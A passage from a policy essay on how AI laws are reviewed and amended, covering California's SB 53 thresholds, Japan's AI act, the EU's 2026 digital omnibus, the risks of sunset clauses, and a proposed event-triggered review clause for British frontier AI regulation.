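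California's SB 53 requires a narrower review, in which the state's Department of Technology recommends each year whether to update the definitions that determine which companies the law covers. The current thresholds are 10^26 FLOP of training computation and, for the heaviest duties, $500 million in annual revenue. The department must consider whether developers could tell before training a model that the law would apply to them. It can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact.

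Californian law has required developers to report serious incidents since January 2026, and the state's emergency office must publish yearly anonymised summaries from January 2027. The department will therefore have better information for its later reviews than for its first.

Japan's act, in full effect since September 2025, relies on guidance and cooperation and contains no fines. Its closing provisions require the government to examine how the act is working in light of developments at home and abroad, and to take any measures it finds necessary. They appear to set no deadline and name no independent reviewer. Another article is closer to a review after an event, because it requires the government to analyse cases where misuse of AI has harmed people's rights and to consider countermeasures. Given Britain's record with reviews that have deadlines, an open-ended duty is unlikely to force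 ministers to do much.

### The EU's digital omnibus

The EU has already revised its AI Act substantially, but outside this review timetable. The Commission proposed the "digital omnibus on AI", a package of amendments, on 19 November 2025. The European Parliament and the member states' governments reached a political deal on 7 May 2026, according to itcko's *EU AI Omnibus*. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July and were the first formal changes to the act.

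The whole process took just over eight months, compared with more than three years for the original text. The EU moved quickly because most high-risk duties were about to start on 2 August. The law firm Garrigues called the timing "the very last minute" in *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The date worked like a sunset clause in reverse, because the duties would begin unless legislators acted.

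The main changes appear in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Subject | Original act | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Duties from August 2026 | Duties from December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties from August 2027 | Duties from August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content | From August 2026 | From December 2026 for systems already on sale |
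| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it |
| Systems that make sexual deepfakes or child abuse images | No specific ban | Banned from December 2026, with conditions |
| Systems built on a provider's own general-purpose model | AI Office may supervise them | AI Office alone supervises most of them and may inspect premises |

The EU said it postponed the duties because the standards were late and many of the national authorities that would supervise companies were not yet in place. Enforcing the duties in August 2026 would have left companies unsure how to comply, which would probably have favored large firms with legal departments over small ones.

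But legislators were changing rules that had never applied, so they had no results to learn from. To justify the weaker duty on staff knowledge, the EU cites the experience of "stakeholders" and the cost to smaller companies. The Commission had presented the omnibus as simplification, and Agence Europe's *Revision of AI Act* found that the European Parliament's first draft report did little to restrain it. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues call the omnibus "widely disputed".

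The delay also weakens protection after it ends, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin can generally stay there without meeting them until its design changes significantly. The extra sixteen months therefore allow more recruitment and credit-scoring systems to qualify for this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

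On balance, the omnibus partly adapted the act and partly weakened it. The missing standards were a real obstacle, but the Commission and the standards bodies had caused the delay, and the public was left to wait longer for protection. The change to staff knowledge looks more like a concession to business. The new bans and the AI Office's inspection powers make the act stricter, and the duties on frontier models remained almost unchanged.

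The bans are the clearest case of adaptation, but the compulsory review is very unlikely to have prompted them, because legislators struck their deal 13 days before the Commission published its finding of a gap. A more likely cause is the public outcry in early 2026 over sexualised images that people had made with xAI's Grok, though no clause required the EU to respond to it.

### The costs of expiry

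If an AI law had a sunset clause, legislators would have to decide whether to renew the law. This could stop an obsolete compute threshold from lasting for decades. But companies spend money on compliance partly because they expect a duty to last. A developer might put off building a good incident-reporting system if the duty to report was going to end in two years.

Renewal also gives opponents another chance to weaken a law, and gives politicians leverage on unrelated issues. In 2017 the Texas lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held up a routine bill to keep the state's medical board and other agencies in existence. He did so to force a special session on other proposals, including one on which toilets transgender people could use. He got the session, and the legislature renewed the agencies during it.

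A law with a sunset clause can lapse even when it has broad support. In July 2023 an American programme to protect dangerous chemical plants from terrorists expired. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but a single senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate. Federal officials lost the power to enforce the programme's security rules, and Congress had not restored that power two years later.

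An AI law would face the same risk, because a developer that dislikes a duty only needs to delay the renewal. The risk is greatest for duties that protect people without their noticing, such as incident reporting, because few voters would complain if these lapsed.

Expiry dates are much better suited to powers that the state might abuse than to duties on developers. An emergency power to shut down a data centre could end after two years unless Parliament renewed it, and each order under it could end after a few days. Duties on developers to report incidents and accept testing should continue by default, with regular reviews. Making Parliament keep or end both in a single vote would repeat the mistake of the Coronavirus Act.

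### Reviews after an event

Reviews on fixed dates are predictable, and nobody can avoid one by arguing that nothing important has happened. Their weakness is that problems arising between reviews must wait for the next one. If reviews are T months apart and a problem is equally likely to appear at any point between them, the average wait is T/2 months. With five-yearly reviews, that is 30 months, during which the length of tasks that models can complete would grow at least 13-fold at the pace AISI reports. With yearly reviews, the average wait is six months, and the growth is about 1.7-fold.

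A serious incident, or a test that finds a dangerous new ability, can trigger a review ahead of schedule. American transport safety has worked this way for decades. The National Transportation Safety Board can react quickly because it hires and pays its investigators before an accident happens. It keeps teams ready to examine every civil aviation accident and also studies near misses. The board became independent of the transport department in 1975, after a controversy over faulty cargo doors on DC-10 aircraft. McCray and colleagues cite a congressional count of well over 10,000 safety recommendations, of which the responsible authorities had carried out more than 80%.

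The Commission originally proposed, in its omnibus, to tie the start of the EU's high-risk duties to the readiness of standards and other support. Duties on stand-alone systems would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that these were ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. Legislators chose the fixed date instead, for legal certainty. Companies could plan for that date, but it ruled out an earlier start if the standards arrived sooner. The proposal was also flawed because the Commission would have decided whether the standards and support were ready while being partly responsible for getting them ready.

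For frontier AI in Britain, a clause could look like this:

Under a model review clause, the Institute would have to notify the Independent Reviewer within 7 days if it found that a frontier model had a capability listed in Schedule 1 of the Act, or learned of a serious incident involving a frontier model. Within 30 days of that notice, the Reviewer would have to publish a report on whether the Act's requirements remained adequate, but could leave out material that would endanger national security. The Secretary of State would then have 30 days to lay before Parliament either draft regulations to change the requirements or a statement of reasons for leaving them unchanged. If the Secretary of State did neither, the interim requirements in Schedule 2 would apply for 90 days to the model concerned and to models of similar capability. The Reviewer could cover several events in one report, but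 would have to publish at least one report every 12 months.

The schedules would be lists at the end of the act. Schedule 1 might list capabilities such as breaking into a hardened network without human help, and Schedule 2 might list interim requirements such as extra testing and tighter limits on who can use the model. Parliament would approve the interim requirements in advance, so officials could not gain unlimited power if a minister failed to respond.

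AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy on 13 November 2026. If the clause had been in force, AISI would have had to notify the reviewer by 20 November, and the report would have been due by 20 December. Ministers would then have had until 19 January 2027, 67 days after testing ended, to tell Parliament whether the existing rules were still good enough. The clause would not have delayed the launch, because stopping a release needs a separate power.

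The trigger works only if AISI can test the model, and during the 17 days without early access it might have found nothing to report. AISI might also hesitate to announce a finding that would start a political process and annoy the developer. It would help to require developers to also report incidents directly to the reviewer. The list of capabilities would need regular pruning, because once one model can break into a hardened network, most later ones will be able to as well, and if every launch set off a review, the reviews would soon become a formality.

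The main reason to keep a yearly report as well is to catch gradual changes, such as the decline in human checking that the medicines regulator found in its sandbox. No single incident would reveal such a decline, but a reviewer could notice it by comparing each year's figures.

The reviewer should not work for AISI, because they might have to criticise its tests or its handling of a finding. Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation is a useful model. A lawyer from outside government does that job part-time, with the security clearance to read secret papers. An AI reviewer would also need a few technical staff.
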